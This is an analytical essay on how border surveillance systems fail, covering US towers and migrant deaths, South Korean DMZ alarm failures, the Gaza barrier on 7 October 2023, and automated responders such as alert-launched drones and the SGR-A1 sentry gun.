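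Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, tested whether surveillance had a funnel effect in one busy Arizona corridor. In The Hill's *Democrats’ ‘smart border’ technology is not a ‘humane’ alternative to Trump’s wall*, the researchers explain that they mapped human remains from before and after SBInet, plotted the area visible from its towers, and used slope, vegetation and terrain to model how hard each route was to walk. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, reports that research on the location of remains shows that towers have pushed people onto more remote and lethal routes.

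The evidence is good enough to take the effect seriously, but "demonstrates" is too strong. The researchers also point out that deaths per 100,000 Border Patrol arrests nearly tripled between 2008 and 2011. Agents did not start using SBInet's main towers until 2010, and those covered only 53 miles, so they can explain at most part of that rise. The government was also building fences in Arizona in those years. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) found a substantial increase in deaths in southern Arizona after Congress authorised them, so comparing deaths before and after SBInet may also pick up the effect of the fences. The researchers accept that the deaths have many causes.

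The link between harder walking and death has better support. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023) studied 2,746 deaths between 1990 and 2022 and found that exertion explained them better than air temperature did. If a tower adds a steep detour to someone's route, the detour is dangerous even on a mild day.

The deaths in New Mexico also have a rival explanation in Operation Lone Star, the border crackdown run by the governor of Texas, which El Paso joined at the end of 2022. The Border Patrol's El Paso sector, which includes all of New Mexico's border, had until then been among the least deadly. From January 2023 to August 2024 it had 299 reported sets of human remains, according to The Texas Tribune's *After El Paso joined Abbott’s border crackdown* (2025). Morales Bernal died during that surge, so the crackdown may help explain why so many people were crossing the desert there, but it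 does not explain why nobody reached a man standing or lying beside a tower.

If people change routes to avoid the towers, deaths should increase outside the towers' range, whereas missed detections and unanswered alerts should lead to deaths inside it. To measure either effect, researchers would need to know how many people took each route, and arrest counts are a poor substitute. *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (Queiroz Fonseca, 2026) reports that Arizona had 89 recorded deaths in 2026 by late October, compared with 102 in all of 2025, although fewer people were crossing. This suggests that each person faced a higher risk, though some of the remains may belong to people who died in earlier years.

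### Deaths missing from CBP's records

CBP could investigate these questions with its own data, but its records of deaths are incomplete. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2020, the medical examiner serving the Tucson area counted 855 sets of suspected migrant remains, while the Border Patrol's Tucson sector counted 488, or 57 per cent as many. The Intercept (2022) reported that the Border Patrol appeared to have begun counting only the remains its own agents found. No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Map and Database* (2025), which covers the whole southern border, lists 20 to 40 per cent more deaths than CBP does, depending on the sector. The group campaigns against US border policy, but its sources include medical examiners and sheriffs.

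Deaths that agents did not discover matter most for judging the towers. Surveillance is more likely to have failed when landfill workers or volunteers find a body that agents did not know about than when agents followed an alert and arrived too late. An audit that used only the remains agents found would make the towers look better than they are.

GAO's *Southwest Border* (2022) concluded that the Border Patrol had not collected and recorded complete data on migrant deaths. It recommended including deaths that outside organisations report, and DHS agreed. In 2026 GAO found that the Border Patrol had not changed its recording practices since GAO's previous review in April 2025. CBP's latest report to Congress also left out required information about the rescue beacons that migrants can use to call for help. According to Straight Arrow News, the omissions included data on where people had found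 remains, which can help the agency decide where to put new beacons.

### No review, and 30 days of footage

The Border Patrol has no requirement or process for checking whether its towers should have detected someone who died. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) cites sources who said the agency had never audited deaths near the towers, although it has been able to since at least 2015. The journalists recommended such an audit and a check of every new death against CBP's internal list of towers.

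A review of this kind could separate failures to detect people from failures to catch those detected, which outsiders cannot tell apart. Suppose 1,000 people cross within range, the tower detects 800 and agents catch 600 of those. Of the 400 who get past, 200 set off an alert and 200 did not. If both groups are equally likely to die, reviewers will find alerts for half of the dead. More agents might have saved that half, while the others needed a better tower. The reviewers could also estimate the tower's probability of detection. The share of the dead with alerts is too low an estimate because agents have removed most of the detected people from the sample. But if CBP knows that agents catch three-quarters of the people its alerts identify, it can calculate the true figure of 80 per cent.

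Using a death near a tower as evidence that the system missed someone would require CBP to keep its alerts and images until somebody finds the body. The agency typically deletes surveillance footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review, and some bodies near the towers lay unnoticed for weeks or months. Gómez Hernández's remains lay on the mountain for about two weeks, so the Border Patrol would have had roughly another two weeks to save any footage of her.

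## The Korean border: alarms that rang and were ignored

South Korea's military has been more open than the US Border Patrol about how its surveillance fails. After each of three crossings of its front line between November 2020 and January 2022, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the country's top military command, announced which devices had worked and what the soldiers watching them had done. A fence sensor failed in the first case, and the alarms rang in the other two.

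### Replacing patrols with a wired fence

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) is a strip of land between the two Koreas, and the border itself, the Military Demarcation Line, runs through the middle. South Korean soldiers guard a fence along the southern edge from bases called general outposts (GOPs). According to Kim's *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system*, they used to patrol the fence on foot. In 2015 the military installed a surveillance system of cameras, thermal observation devices and optical cable that registers pressure on the wire.

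When a person or animal crosses or cuts the fence, the cable should set off an alarm, and a standby unit on five minutes' notice should go to the spot. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) describes overlapping cameras and thermal devices that cover the gaps left when the military withdrew guard posts. If one device fails, the others can make up for it only if somebody notices what they record.

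The ministry had promoted the system as able to defend the front with fewer troops. Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, reports that every company competing to build it failed the evaluation, including S-1, a Samsung affiliate. The military then greatly relaxed the performance requirements, much as CBP did with SBInet. Yang blames commanders who wanted to claim the installation as an achievement. Soldiers also had more fence to search after an alarm because the detection zones were long, at about 50 metres each on the western and central fronts and 30 metres on the eastern front, compared with a few metres at civilian airports.

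### November 2020: loose screws

On the night of 3 November 2020, a North Korean man who said he had been a gymnast climbed over the fence on the eastern front. The fence's sensors did not set off an alarm, and soldiers caught him 14 hours after he crossed, according to The Korea Times' *Military inspects security posture following North Korean's border crossing* (2020). About three weeks later, South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed loose screws in the sensors. Inspectors had found the fence pressed down, which should have triggered an alarm, according to the BBC's *North Korea defectors*. The military promised to check every sensor on the border.

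The sensing link failed because of poor maintenance, and the control room presumably could not tell a sensor with a loose screw from a working one on a quiet night. But the loose screws explain only why the fence raised no alarm. According to Yang, in *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front*, soldiers had been watching the man live on a thermal device, and the inspectors also had to find out why troops set off late. The dispatch link therefore also failed, because of people as well as equipment.

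### February 2021: ten recordings of one swimmer

In the early hours of 16 February 2021, another North Korean man came ashore on the east coast in a diving suit after swimming for about six hours. The JCS found that cameras caught him ten times and soldiers missed him eight times, according to Han and Lee (2021), in *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*, and Yang, in *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*.

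| Time | Cameras | Recordings | Alarms | Soldiers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05–1:38 a.m. | Four on the coast | 5 | 2 | None |
| 4:12–4:14 a.m. | Navy fence cameras | 3 | 0 | None |
| 4:16–4:18 a.m. | Checkpoint farther inland | 2 | Not reported | A guard identified him |

The count of ten makes the soldiers look worse than the alarms alone would. Investigators found the recordings afterwards, when they knew where and when to look. That night, at most two of the first eight recordings came with an alarm. Soldiers could have noticed the others only if they happened to be looking at the right screen.

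The soldiers acted on neither alarm. One was adjusting the computerised system when an alarm sounded, took it for an error and ignored it, according to an official quoted by KPBS (2021). Another missed the second alarm because he was on a work phone call. The sensors and alerts had worked well enough to catch the man, and the failure came at the identification stage. The equipment also failed later, when the navy's cameras filmed him three times without raising an alarm.

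After the checkpoint guard recognised him, the information took another 31 minutes to reach senior commanders. Soldiers caught him at 7:27 a.m., more than six hours after he landed.

He had passed under the coastal fence through a drain 90 centimetres wide whose barrier had corroded. The drain was missing from the list of facilities managed by the 22nd Division, which was responsible for the area. In July 2020, after a man returned to the North through a drain, the authorities had ordered all border units to check the barriers inside their drains, but the 22nd had not done so. It guarded 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while other front-line divisions guarded 25 to 40 kilometres of land.

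### January 2022: the wrong minutes of footage

On 1 January 2022, a man crossed the fence in the other direction. The military believes he was the gymnast from November 2020, returning home. *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* (Shim, 2022) gives the times from the JCS investigation. A camera showed him near the Civilian Control Line, which limits public access to the border area, at 12:51 p.m. Soldiers broadcast a warning and did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence, and this time the alarm rang.

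Three cameras recorded the man five times, but the soldiers watching them missed him, partly because the picture was blurred. Six soldiers went to the fence, looked for damage and reported nothing abnormal. The unit then replayed the footage and still did not see him, because the server's clock was about four minutes off, so they were watching the wrong part of the recording. Staff should have synchronised the clocks twice a day. According to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*, the chief of the battalion's control room closed the case without telling his superiors. Yang says the man crossed the fence at 12:51 p.m., but seems to confuse the crossing with the earlier sighting. Shim's time fits the JCS account that the search began about three hours after the alarm.

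A thermal device detected the man inside the DMZ at 9:17 p.m. The battalion commander assumed he was a North Korean coming south, and by 10:49 p.m. the man had crossed the demarcation line.

In this case the sensor, alarm and dispatch all worked, but identification failed, first at the fence and again in the DMZ. The clock error was an equipment fault that soldiers had caused by skipping a routine task. A sharper camera might have shown the man climbing, but it would not have corrected the clock or shown the commander which way he was walking.

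### Negligence or a predictable response?

The JCS said that the soldiers on duty in February 2021 had failed to follow procedure, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times* blamed the missed alarms on negligence. The division's commander lost his post. The criticism is fair in a narrow sense, since the soldiers were supposed to check these alarms and did not.

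But the JCS had already measured how often the system gave false alarms. Its analysis of the front-line equipment from February to June 2020 found that one sounded every 4 minutes and 30 seconds on average at each company's outpost, or 320 times a day, according to Yang's article on the defective system. A bird landing on the fence or a strong wind could cause one.

The JCS did the analysis to justify buying a replacement, so it had a reason to show the old system at its worst. The figure is also for the land fence, while the swimmer set off alarms on coastal cameras. However, Yang (2021) reports that inspectors who examined the 22nd Division in March 2021 also found frequent false alarms.

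They blamed ageing equipment, though the system was about six years old. Repairs alone would probably not have solved the problem. The military logged 2,749 faults across the front-line system between September 2015 and August 2020, or about 1.5 a day, while a single outpost had 320 false alarms a day. Old sensors can become oversensitive without anyone logging a fault, but most of the alarms probably came from equipment reacting to harmless events.

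At 320 false alarms a day, an outpost gets about 117,000 a year. If one real intruder crosses there that year, a soldier who dismisses every alarm without looking will be wrong once. The students in the 1995 alarm experiment answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so at this rate they would have answered almost none.

The workload also limits how soldiers can check alarms. Spending one minute on the cameras for each alarm takes 5 hours and 20 minutes a day, which one person on constant watch could manage on a calm day. Sending a patrol each time is impractical because, at half an hour a trip, it would keep nearly seven patrols out around the clock. Soldiers must therefore check most alarms with a quick look at a screen, and wind can set off many at once.

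The soldier who ignored the first alarm in February 2021 was also adjusting the system and had good reason to think he had caused the alarm, so his mistake was predictable. The phone call was a separate problem, because a distracted soldier can miss even a reliable alarm. A second person at the desk would have guarded against both problems.

The January 2022 case shows that long experience of false alarms can mislead even soldiers who respond. Suppose one in 10,000 alarms that bring out a patrol is a real crossing, and that a patrol looking for damage misses half of the people who climb without breaking anything. If the patrol finds nothing, the chance that someone crossed is about one in 20,000. Closing the case is then almost always correct, but doing so every time still lets half the climbers through. The control room chief should have reported the alarm, but his judgement was a poor last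 safeguard against something he might never see during his service.

Records of other nights could show whether operators in the same control room normally checked every alarm. If they did, the soldiers on duty in February 2021 were negligent, but if they had been dismissing most alarms for months, their commanders had tolerated the practice. Press accounts of the JCS findings do not say how often operators dismissed alarms. On the evidence available, the soldiers broke the rules in a way that their commanders should have expected, and replacing a general did nothing about the alarms. The military had also dismissed commanders after a North Korean soldier walked up to an outpost and knocked on the door in 2012, and again after the July 2020 crossing.

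### Cameras that tell people from animals

In April 2021 the ministry announced an AI upgrade to the 22nd Division's system that it said would greatly reduce false alarms. It also planned to expand the division's reserve battalion from about 40 people to about 500. That June the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which buys the military's equipment, announced trials of AI software to analyse camera footage and of a camera robot that runs along a rail. Dominguez and Cazalet, in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, report DAPA's claim that the robot could detect moving objects 30 centimetres across at more than a kilometre by day and more than 200 metres at night. DAPA announced these specifications before the trials, and they did not include a false alarm rate.

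DAPA began a larger upgrade in 2022. It field-tested new thermal cameras in 2023 and gave the contract to S-1, one of the companies that had failed the original evaluation. The software distinguishes people from wildlife. The company finished installing the cameras in the 22nd Division and some coastal units in December 2024, and DAPA switched them on at a ceremony the following month.

DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) describes the 2023 evaluation as successful, but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. DAPA said the cameras had helped reduce weaknesses caused by false alarms, also without giving a figure. It had earlier declined to give the defence publisher Janes more information about the cameras, according to Majumdar's *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*. The military could easily compare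 false alarms before and after the new cameras, since it counted them at each outpost in 2020 and could repeat the count.

A large fall in false alarms would deal with the main problem of February 2021 if the software also raises alarms for people the old cameras filmed without raising one. But the software might also dismiss a crawling person as an animal, as Anduril's might dismiss a smuggler on a bicycle. Human sentries made a similar mistake in July 2020, when they took a man swimming north for floating debris, although military equipment had recorded him seven times. Yang reports calls for repeated tests in different seasons. He also quotes a military official who said in 2021 that no local officer understood what the planned AI equipment was or how it worked.

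### Fewer soldiers to answer the alarms

The ministry is now planning much deeper cuts to the guard force. In April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that an AI-based system would let about 6,000 soldiers guard the GOP line, down from 22,000 (Financial News, 2026). The target date is 2040, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reported in October that the army also intends to create specialised brigades for border guard duty.

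The plan keeps 27 per cent of the soldiers. If the number who check alarms falls in the same proportion, the AI must remove 73 per cent of false alarms to keep each soldier's workload the same. If it removes half, each soldier will handle nearly twice as many false alarms as before. The ministry might avoid this by keeping more people in the control rooms and relying on the mobile response units it also plans. Specialised guards might also keep the clocks synchronised and the list of drains complete more reliably than an overstretched division did.

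Computing power may be another obstacle. Asia Economy reported in April 2026 that the ministry had about 1 per cent of the graphics processors it needed for its AI projects. That figure covers the whole ministry, and cameras can run recognition software on much smaller processors, so it is weak evidence that the border system will fail. The lack of false alarm figures is more serious, because without them nobody outside the military can judge whether 6,000 soldiers will be enough.

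## The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel's army had already made the kind of cut that South Korea is planning, reducing the number of soldiers on the border with the Gaza Strip partly because commanders trusted the high-tech barrier there. On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian militant group that governed Gaza, broke through the barrier, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Soldiers watching the cameras reported the attack within minutes, but too few troops were behind the barrier to stop it.

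### Wall, fence, cameras and guns

In December 2021, Israel announced that the barrier was complete. According to DW, it was 65 kilometres long and included an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels, a fence six metres high, a sea barrier, radar and control rooms. The Algemeiner's *Hamas Massacre and Gaza War Shows Technological Superiority Can’t Bring Peace* (2023) puts the cost at 3.5 billion shekels, about $1.1 billion at the time, and describes cameras covering the whole area and remotely controlled weapons linked to the detection system. The army had used such weapons on the older fence for years. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes unmanned armoured towers about 15 feet tall, each with cameras and a machine gun that a soldier operated remotely.

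The soldiers who watched the screens, known as observers, were all women. Some worked at the Nahal Oz base, less than a kilometre from Gaza. Observers identified what the cameras showed and reported it to troops in the field and to their superiors, who decided what it meant and what to do.

In 2019 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the barrier would stop terrorists from "penetrating into our territory on the ground", according to DW's *Israel builds new barrier along Gaza Strip border* (2019). When it was completed, the defence minister, Benny Gantz, called it an "iron wall" that would give Israelis a sense of security. The military's chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, described it as a key part of the country's defence concept, according to Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*.

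After the attack, army investigators described the barrier's purpose more narrowly, saying it was meant to handle riots and to delay or disrupt small groups, and was never intended to stop a large invasion (The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*). The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found in its own inquiry that Israel had believed the barrier was more fortified than it was (Michigan Public, 2025).

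### Detected in two minutes

The attack began with rocket fire at 6:29 a.m. Early on, the attackers disabled cameras, communications and some of the remotely controlled guns, according to the Middle East Institute, an American research centre. They crossed at many places at once. The army's inquiries found 114 breaches, about one for every 570 metres of border.

The army had prepared for a much smaller attack. Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, had assessed the worst case as about 70 attackers crossing at two places, according to *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* (Zitun). *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that the army had planned for up to eight crossing points and that the attackers used more than 60 routes. The two planning figures may count different things, but by either one the army faced many times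 the number of crossings it had planned for. Middle East Eye reported that 767 soldiers were guarding the border that morning, or about 12 per kilometre.

The observers at Nahal Oz detected and reported the attack, as they were supposed to. According to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an account of the army's inquiry into the base, one of them saw a group of attackers at 6:31, before it reached the fence. Others reported breaches at 6:33 and 6:38, and by 6:42 their platoon commander had told all forces where the attackers and the army's own units were. Based on that report, the brigade sent its reserves towards the base.

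The base held 162 soldiers, about half the weekday number, and only one was guarding its entrance. About 250 attackers eventually entered, and the base fell before 9 a.m. The first special forces arrived at about 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the first report. Fifty-three soldiers died there, including 15 or 16 observers, depending on the source. The attackers abducted seven more observers. Former observers and bereaved parents later testified that the army had given the observers no weapons and no training for an attack on their base.

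Senior commanders learned what was happening much more slowly than the observers did. The Jerusalem Post reports the army's estimates of how many of the breaches the commanders knew about.

| Time | Share of the 114 breaches known | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | 40% | 46 |
| 10:00 a.m. | 60% | 68 |
| 11:30 a.m. | 85% | 97 |

The delay had a human cause as well as a technical one. Headquarters relied on the commander of the Gaza Division, Avi Rosenfeld, for updates, and it did not occur to his superiors that the attackers might have overrun his headquarters. He had announced multiple infiltrations at 6:37 but never told them that his division was defeated. Officers said they would have acted more urgently if he had. They did not realise until about noon that the division had collapsed. A control room that assumes all is well when it hears no bad news will make this mistake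 whenever an attacker cuts off the people who would report the attack.

### What the observers had reported

The observers had been describing unusual activity for months. *IDF surveillance troops testify to glitches, neglect, no warfare training* (Sokol, 2024) reports what several former observers told a civilian commission, which bereaved families had helped to set up, in September 2024. Amit Yerushalmi had watched Hamas training sessions increase from once or twice a month to several a day, some of them outside the usual training sites. She also saw convoys of up to 30 pickup trucks carrying armed men along the border. Margaret Weinstein described explosive charges going off near the fence, which she and her colleagues took as a test of the army's reaction.

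Weinstein said the observers passed everything on, but "we only report", and interpretation was their superiors' job. According to Israel National News, an army inquiry into intelligence collection partly confirmed this, finding that the observers' warnings had reached the division's command, its intelligence officer and the regional commanders, who did not interpret them as signs of preparations for an attack.

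Army investigators also concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level of intelligence, had detected "any sign of this event in advance", Zitun reports. This is defensible if "this event" means an attack on that particular morning, since no border observer claimed to know the date, but it is wrong if it means that nobody saw Hamas preparing a large attack. The same inquiries listed at least ten warning signs over the previous two years. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the US government, concluded in 2024 that many border observers and working-level analysts had correctly judged that Hamas was preparing a large-scale attack, and had reported it.

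Commanders discounted the reports mainly because they contradicted the belief among senior officers that Hamas wanted calm and would give some warning before a war. Commanders who held that belief could interpret more frequent Hamas training as routine or as a show of strength. The army found that analysts also focused on Hamas's intentions rather than its capabilities, which were what the observers could see.

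Several observers say their superiors also took them less seriously because they were women. This is plausible, but the evidence cannot separate the effect of their sex from that of their rank. Junior analysts raised the alarm too and got the same response, so low-ranking people who contradicted the prevailing view may have had little chance of being heard, regardless of sex.

In fairness to the commanders, the observers' reports look clearer in hindsight, and the public record does not show how many similar warnings had come to nothing. The army could check this by listing every report of unusual activity since 2021 and what commanders did about each.

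### Did the technology fail?

Some of the surveillance equipment clearly failed. Only three of the five surveillance balloons in the area were working, according to the army's inquiry, and Roni Lifshitz, an observer who had served for at least a year, said the balloons had been down for most of that time. Cameras often broke, and the observers heard that there was no money for new ones. On the night before the attack, a Hamas platoon received its orders one or two kilometres from the border, in an area the army was supposed to be watching, and nobody noticed.

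The system was also fragile. The attackers could disable cameras and guns that had worked for years, because ordinary use had never tested whether they would survive a deliberate attack on all of them at once. Availability figures would not have revealed this weakness.

At Nahal Oz the observers saw the attackers before they reached the fence, and commanders still could not stop them, so a failure to detect people at the fence cannot explain the outcome. Better cameras might have shown the briefing the night before, but commanders already had other signs and would still have had to act on it. According to Israel National News, a committee of military experts under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and concluded in November 2025 that the failure did not come from a lack of information.

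### Did confidence thin out the troops?

The Israeli army's investigators found that excessive confidence in the fence had led the army to reduce the number of troops on the border. They also concluded that the fence is of little use unless it is backed by all three of surveillance, firepower and personnel. The military correspondent Yossi Yehoshua wrote that Israel's leaders had become addicted to intelligence from advanced technology and had grown complacent (Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*).

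The shortage of troops had causes besides confidence in the barrier. The weekend cut at Nahal Oz came from a policy, about five years old, that let soldiers go home on the assumption that attacks would come on weekdays. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu had ordered the army to concentrate on Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank. If leaders believed that Hamas did not want a war, they might have moved troops away from a weaker fence too. Tamir Hayman, a former head of military intelligence, said that the inquiries explained what had happened but not why. The published findings do not include an estimate of how many soldiers the army would have kept on the border without the new barrier, so its share of the reduction is unknown.

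The evidence best supports a combination of causes. The barrier was built to stop small groups, commanders came to rely on it against every threat, and the belief that Hamas was deterred made that reliance feel safe. A hypothetical example shows why nobody would have noticed the drawbacks of a smaller reserve.

| Share of attacks stopped | Small infiltration | Prepared mass attack |
|---|---|---|
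| By the barrier alone | 95% | 5% |
| With a reserve that stops 80% of the rest | 99% | 81% |
| With a reserve that stops 40% of the rest | 97% | 43% |

Halving the reserve's success rate lowers the overall success rate by two percentage points for the attacks an army sees in ordinary years, and by 38 points for a mass attack of a kind it has not yet seen. A real reserve would do worse against thousands of people than against a handful, so the figures for the mass attack are too optimistic, but the difference between the columns would remain.

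### What a quiet border can prove

The barrier had been complete for 22 months when Hamas attacked. Even if large attacks came at random, that would be a short record by which to judge it. If they averaged one a year, there would be a 16 per cent chance of seeing none in that time, and if they averaged one every two years, the chance would be 40 per cent.

Hamas had considered attacking in 2021, and the Israeli army later learned from captured documents and interrogations that Hamas had come close to invading three more times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israeli intelligence noticed none of the three, according to The Jerusalem Post. Those months seemed quiet to Israel and probably added to its confidence in the barrier. Hamas had postponed the attack to improve the readiness of its elite fighters, so the quiet partly reflected its preparations.

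Quiet is evidence of deterrence only if it is more likely when the enemy is deterred than when the enemy is preparing to attack. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that an attack is being prepared at 20 per cent and thinks a quiet month is equally likely whether or not it is. Another quiet month should leave the estimate at 20 per cent. If observers then report a sharp rise in training, which the analyst thinks would happen 60 per cent of the time if an attack were coming and 15 per cent if not, the estimate should rise to 50 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the observers' reports before 7 October deserved more weight than the calm did.

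The success of one part of the barrier was also little evidence that the rest would work. Israel's leaders believed that the underground wall had cut infiltration to a minimum, and it does seem to have discouraged tunnelling, but investigators found that it pushed Hamas to plan an attack above ground instead. The inquiry at Nahal Oz found that Hamas had used drones, soldiers' social media posts and the army's drills to learn the base's weaknesses and how long help would take to arrive. The army made few changes to its equipment and routines in response, while Hamas improved its plan each year.

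On 6 October, commanders pulled back snipers who had been reinforcing the border near Nahal Oz, because the area was unusually quiet and empty. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained away the signs they had. They also kept those signs from the troops on the border, to avoid revealing how they had obtained them.

A realistic exercise would have taught the army more than the quiet on the border did, and the army could have based one on a Hamas attack plan that Israeli intelligence had and called "Jericho Wall". In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan, but nothing followed. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that a Southern Command document of about 60 pages that November devoted a single page to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". Four months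 before the attack, a brigade exercise included a raid on an outpost near the Nahal Oz base, but the army never practised defending the base itself.

### Who can investigate

Most of what the public knows comes from the army's investigations of itself. It published the main ones in February 2025, but the early releases left out completed reports on the Gaza Division and on Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, according to Ynet's *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’*. In December 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, asked for an external state commission, arguing that the army should not be the only body examined, Ynet reported.

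The State Comptroller, Israel's national auditor, could have supplied an outside view, but in June 2026 the High Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority in his 7 October investigations, a decision that affected four planned reports. *High Court Accepts the Petitions Against the Comptroller* (Bandel, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that one judge held that the comptroller may not examine policy and strategy, and another that he may examine only how officials made decisions. On that reasoning, he probably could not judge whether Israel was right to rely on a barrier, though he might still examine whether anyone had checked the assumptions behind it.

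In July 2023, auditors from the office of Israel's State Comptroller made a one-day surprise visit to eight army posts on the border with Lebanon. Their report, *The Operational Routine in Border Protection Within the Northern Command* (2025), says that fence alerts sometimes reached ten a night and that soldiers had to go out to each one. That is far fewer than the 320 false alarms a day at a South Korean outpost, but the auditors warned that frequent alerts without an enemy could erode the soldiers' vigilance, and they advised the army to keep looking for ways to reduce false alarms. The army replied on 27 September 2023, ten days before the attack from Gaza, and the public version of the report appeared in April 2025. Ynet's *Warnings ignored* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the comptroller's post was vacant and the office still had no power to enforce its recommendations.

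## Systems that act on an alert: drones, sentry guns and lasers

In most of the systems described so far, an alert goes to a person, who decides how to respond. Soldiers also operated the remotely controlled guns on the Gaza barrier. Newer systems can respond without a human decision or leave people only seconds to decide. The US Border Patrol is studying drones that would take off when a sensor raises an alert, and South Korea has tested a sentry gun that may have been able to fire by itself. In February 2026 the US military shot down a CBP drone with a laser, about two weeks after CBP reportedly fired a similar weapon at a party balloon.

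### What one false alarm costs

A system can respond to an alert by notifying someone, launching a machine or using force. The same sensor could trigger any of these, but its mistakes would have very different consequences depending on the response.

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify an agent | A glance at a phone, or a 45-minute trip | Only the time is lost |
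| Launch a drone | Perhaps an hour of flying and recharging, and video of someone doing nothing wrong | Mostly, if it deletes the video |
| Use force | A destroyed aircraft, an injury or a death | Not an injury or a death |

In the opening example, agents spend about 37 hours a day on 49.5 false alerts. A gun that fired on every alert would shoot at something harmless about 50 times a day.

Acting on every alert is worthwhile only if the gains from the true alerts outweigh the harm from the false ones. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real target and C the cost of acting on a harmless one. With D, F and b again standing for the detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate, the highest tolerable value of F is:

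F = (D × b × B) ÷ ((1 − b) × C)

Suppose catching one person is worth ten wasted trips. With D at 0.9 and b at 0.01, agents can tolerate a false alarm rate of about 9 per cent, so alerts from the example's sensors, which have a rate of 5 per cent, are worth answering. Now suppose the sensors control a gun, and that shooting an innocent person is 1,000 times as bad as letting a real attacker through. The tolerable rate falls to one false alarm in about 110,000 harmless movements, and the sensors' rate is more than 5,000 times higher than that.

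People will disagree about these ratios, but the tolerable rate always falls in proportion to the harm a mistake does. It also falls as real targets become rarer. With one attacker a day instead of ten, the limit for the gun would be about one in 1.1 million.

### Drones that launch from a dock

The Border Patrol wants to keep drones in docking stations and launch them when a tower, ground sensor or other system raises an alert. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes procurement records published on 6 November. The drones would take off within five minutes of an alert, with a goal of three. Their software would detect and track people, vehicles and suspected contraband, by day or night, and send agents live video and locations. The drones could then return, land and recharge on their own.

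The records do not show that CBP has decided to buy any of these drones. It was still finding out what companies could offer, and might invite some companies to demonstrate them. HigherGov's *Drone as First Responder* (2025) also lists a CBP purchase worth up to $1 million, but as a forecast, not a contract.

Sending a docked drone to a ground sensor alert resembles police programmes in which drones fly to emergency calls. Tucson's police and fire departments expect their drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). In those programmes, a person has usually reported something before the drone takes off. *Texas National Guard Drone Teams Support Border Partners, Strengthen Guard Readiness* (Sherman, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a homeowner reported two people in thick brush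 and Border Patrol agents searched on foot before asking a National Guard team to launch a drone. A drone that responded to a ground sensor would take off without a person first reporting or checking anything.

Agents could use the drone's video to filter out false alerts. If an agent needs three minutes of video to recognise a cow, dismissing the 49.5 false alerts takes about two and a half hours a day instead of 37. CBP planned to use its Predators this way but seldom did. A fast response would also help, because someone walking at two miles an hour covers only about 300 yards in five minutes.

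These savings depend on having a drone ready. Suppose each flight and recharge takes an hour and alerts arrive at random. With three drones, about 27 per cent of the alerts in the example would come when none was available, according to the formula engineers use to decide how many telephone lines an exchange needs. Without false alarms, a single drone would miss about the same share, so false alarms triple the number of drones needed for the same service.

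A needless flight also intrudes on the people below. Writing for EFF, Lipton (2026) warned in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* that police drones extend surveillance to places patrol officers typically cannot reach. On the border, much of that surveillance would fall on ranchers and hikers. A flight that finds nothing could also lead agents to close an alert too readily, as happened after the South Korean patrol's search found nothing in January 2022.

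### South Korea's sentry gun

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean defence manufacturer, built the SGR-A1 to guard the DMZ. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a stationary robot with low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that could spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. The robot could issue spoken warnings and recognise gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. It carried a machine gun with a range of 800 metres.

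Accounts agree that the robot could watch and warn on its own, but they disagree about who decided to fire. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on a person's command. One with a human "on the loop" can choose and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can switch it off.

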